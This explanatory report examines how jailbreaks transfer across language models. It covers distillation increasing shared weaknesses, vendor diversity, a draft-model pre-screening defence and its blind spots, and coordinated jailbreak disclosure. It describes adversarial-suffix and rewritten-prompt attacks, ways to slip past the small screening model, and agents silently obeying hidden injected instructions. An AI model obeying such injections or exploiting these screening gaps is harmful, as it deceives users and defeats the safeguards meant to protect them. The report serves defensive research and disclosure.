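Even before distillation, an attacker needed only one or two attacks per request to break half of either pool. Distillation reduced the number needed to break all of either pool. DeepSeek-R1's answers reduced it more for the pool of eight, and Claude's reduced it more for the pool of six.

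The paper's abstract and main results attribute the answers to Claude Opus 4.6, but its introduction and parts of its appendix attribute them to Opus 4.5.

The drop may also have causes other than shared weaknesses. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues count a model as already compromised if it answers the harmful request with no attack added. If further training makes models refuse less, the group becomes easier to break even if the models are no more alike than before. The six models in the pool also started as base models without safety tuning, so distillation may have taught them to answer every kind of request more fully, including harmful ones.

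Two other experiments suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. In a pool of ten small language models trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, SAR for 85% coverage fell by 15.0%, while the average robustness of individual models fell by only 5.3%. The researchers also trained 20 handwritten-digit classifiers on one teacher's labels. Fewer attacks were then needed to break 85% of them, with no noticeable change in how easily each one broke. A better control for language models would be to train each model in the pool on a different teacher's answers. If the number of attacks fell just as much, the shared teacher could not be the reason.

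The main tests used optimised adversarial suffixes, so the figures in the table don't describe natural-language attacks. An appendix reports a test with readable prompts, in which a language model rewrote each harmful request using known jailbreak strategies and feedback from the models under attack. The researchers say they found the same trend, but they chose the worst cases separately for each pool, 25 requests before distillation and 22 after, so the comparison is weak evidence that distillation makes models share weaknesses to readable attacks.

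### When mixing vendors helps

Whether mixing models from different vendors makes a system safer depends on how it combines them. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of breaking each of three models.

| Relation between the models | Harm requires all three to break | Harm requires only one to break |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1% | 27% |
| Always break together | 10% | 10% |

Using different models makes the system much safer if all three have to approve a payment, but less safe if any one of them can make the payment alone, because the attacker then has three different chances. A company that splits its work among several vendors' agents may limit how many an attack can hijack but make it more likely that at least one is hijacked.

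Copies of the same model provide little protection. A common formula for the number of independent opinions that N correlated ones are worth is

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of 0.679 between copies of the same model that were making forecasts. Ten copies were therefore worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single one at 70.2%.

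A group of different models usually does better than copies of one model, but by less than the number of models suggests. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study of software reliability by Ron and colleagues, in which combining models gave less than half the improvement expected if the models failed independently. The result depended far more on which models they combined than on the programming language or the prompts.

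*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined models that judge other models' answers. Two judges trained the same way on the same base model, but with different random seeds, had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Using a different family of models didn't consistently make the errors more varied. On one benchmark, the majority of judges was wrong about 319 items, and removing one cluster of similar judges corrected the majority verdict on 150 of them. These results concern judging errors rather than attacks. For jailbreaks, Chang and colleagues found that separate pretraining runs do give models some different weaknesses.

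Customers who buy from different vendors can still end up with models that share weaknesses, because the models may have a common origin. Two companies may adapt the same open-weight model or train on answers from the same competitor's model, and customers may have no way to find out. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from Writer, another AI company, chose the same answer on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

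Since labels are unreliable, deployers could compare what the models write. Tieman and Markou (2026) tested this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, using a measure based on file compression. If two answers contain similar patterns, a compression program can store them together in little more space than one alone. With C for compressed size, the distance between answers x and y is

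distance = (C(x and y together) − smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / larger of C(x) and C(y)

If two answers take up 100 and 120 bytes separately and 150 bytes together, their distance is (150 − 100) / 120, or about 0.42. The researchers shuffled the text to measure how much similarity comes only from character frequency, then adjusted for it.

They applied this to 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts, then checked how often the same models shared wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. Shared errors beyond chance averaged 0.167 for the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 for the pairs that wrote least alike. Sorting the pairs by similarity of meaning instead gave nearly equal averages (0.141 and 0.139). The compression measure could help a deployer choose between vendors, although its overall relationship with shared errors was weak and the study didn't test attacks. Deployers would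 need to repeat the check after each update, because a new version may resemble its competitors more than the old one did.

Parts of a system that don't use a language model can provide more reliable independence. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), about AI agents that manage investments, recommends drawing agents from several models and combining them with fixed mathematical methods. Similarly, a bank could require a person to approve any large payment to a new account. A story or poem can't stop a fixed rule from applying. But such rules work only for actions that someone can specify in advance, and they can't detect dangerous instructions in a paragraph of text.

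### Using transfer to detect attacks

Defenders may also be able to use transfer. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, from May 2026, proposes testing each prompt on a small model before sending it to a large one. If jailbreaks transfer, the small model should often give an unsafe answer to an attack but almost never to an ordinary question.

1. A small model writes 20 draft answers to the prompt.
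2. A safety classifier labels each draft as safe or unsafe.
3. If more than 15% of the drafts are unsafe, the system refuses the prompt.
4. Otherwise, the large model answers it.

The user never sees the drafts, so their quality hardly matters. The small models in the main tests had only 125 million and 135 million parameters, while two of the three large models had at least 70 billion. The small model also doesn't have to produce an unsafe draft every time, since a few are enough to block the prompt.

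With the better of the two small models, this method let through 32% fewer attacks on average than using the same classifier on the prompt alone. It let through 17% fewer than checking the large model's finished answer, and was much faster because the large model didn't have to write an answer first. For one kind of attack on Llama 3 70B, detection took less than a second instead of 102 seconds.

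Compared with checking the prompt alone, the method let through 57% fewer adversarial suffixes but only 8% fewer prompts from AutoDAN, a program that writes readable jailbreaks. The average improvement therefore overstates how much the method would help against natural-language attacks.

An attacker might also write a prompt that the large model understands and the small one doesn't. The researchers argue that this would be difficult because the two models split text into tokens differently. That difference is a reasonable defence against suffixes tuned to particular tokens, but a subtle metaphor could confuse a tiny model however it splits the words. In the poetry study, small models sometimes resisted an attack better than larger ones, perhaps because they failed to understand it. A small model that resists an attack because it doesn't understand it would not warn the defender.

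The system accepted 98% of harmless prompts, the same as the ordinary classifier. The prompts were general writing and reasoning tasks, so the result doesn't show how often the system would block legitimate questions about subjects such as chemistry or security. If many companies used the same small model and classifier, an attack that got past one company's screening might get past every company's.

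### Telling several companies about one flaw

When an attack transfers, every affected company needs to know about it, but telling them all is hard. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only major developers that offer any concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both pay for reports about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but researchers have to be accepted onto each programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. The agreements don't clearly allow researchers to tell other companies that a jailbreak also works on their models.

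Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak. The email included partly redacted evidence that the company's model had explained how to build a chemical weapon, but Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper also ran the September 2026 test of 23 models, and began reporting the jailbreak used in that test a year before publishing the results. Some developers fixed the weakness, while others released new models that still had it.

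Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks on Claude Fable 5 is more open, because anyone can report a flaw without signing a confidentiality agreement and researchers may tell other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want other developers to adopt similar rules and extend them to other kinds of harm.

They also propose an independent organisation that would receive reports, judge their severity and notify every affected company at once. Details would stay confidential for a limited time while the companies prepared a fix. The organisation would resemble the CERT Coordination Center in the United States, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) made a similar proposal, also because a flaw in one AI system is often present in others.

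A tool released in July 2026 could provide part of this. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more, because each has its own form. With their tool, FLARE-AI, users answer at least six questions to produce one report for all affected developers, as well as security bodies and incident databases. For now, it sends reports directly to only a few organisations that have agreed to receive them.

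Faster reporting won't necessarily lead to faster fixes. A software company can often correct the faulty line of code, but a jailbreak may exploit a general tendency of the model, so blocking one wording can leave others working. Sharing a jailbreak with more organisations also increases the risk that it leaks before every company has a defence. A leak is most dangerous when the attack works on many models, but those attacks are also the most important to share.

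### Official responses and real incidents

Officials have worried for some time about AI monoculture, in which many organisations depend on the same few models. Bommasani and colleagues noted in 2022 that Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, had raised this risk. But government security tests, such as those of the UK AI Security Institute, mostly cover one system at a time.

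The US government also responded to a single product when it restricted access to Claude Fable 5. But Anthropic afterwards worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has also arranged for its members to share information about flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use this arrangement.

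There appears to be no public record of one attack causing harm through several companies' models at the same time. People have used jailbreaks for real crimes, however. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and attack plans, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. These cases don't show a single attack spreading across many systems.

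The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that none has happened. Confidentiality agreements keep many findings private, and companies may have reason not to document flaws that could count against them in court. Prompt injections are especially easy to miss, because an agent can carry out a hidden instruction without mentioning it to the user. Unless companies compare records, each may see a few unexplained actions by its own agents and never learn that the same web page caused them all.
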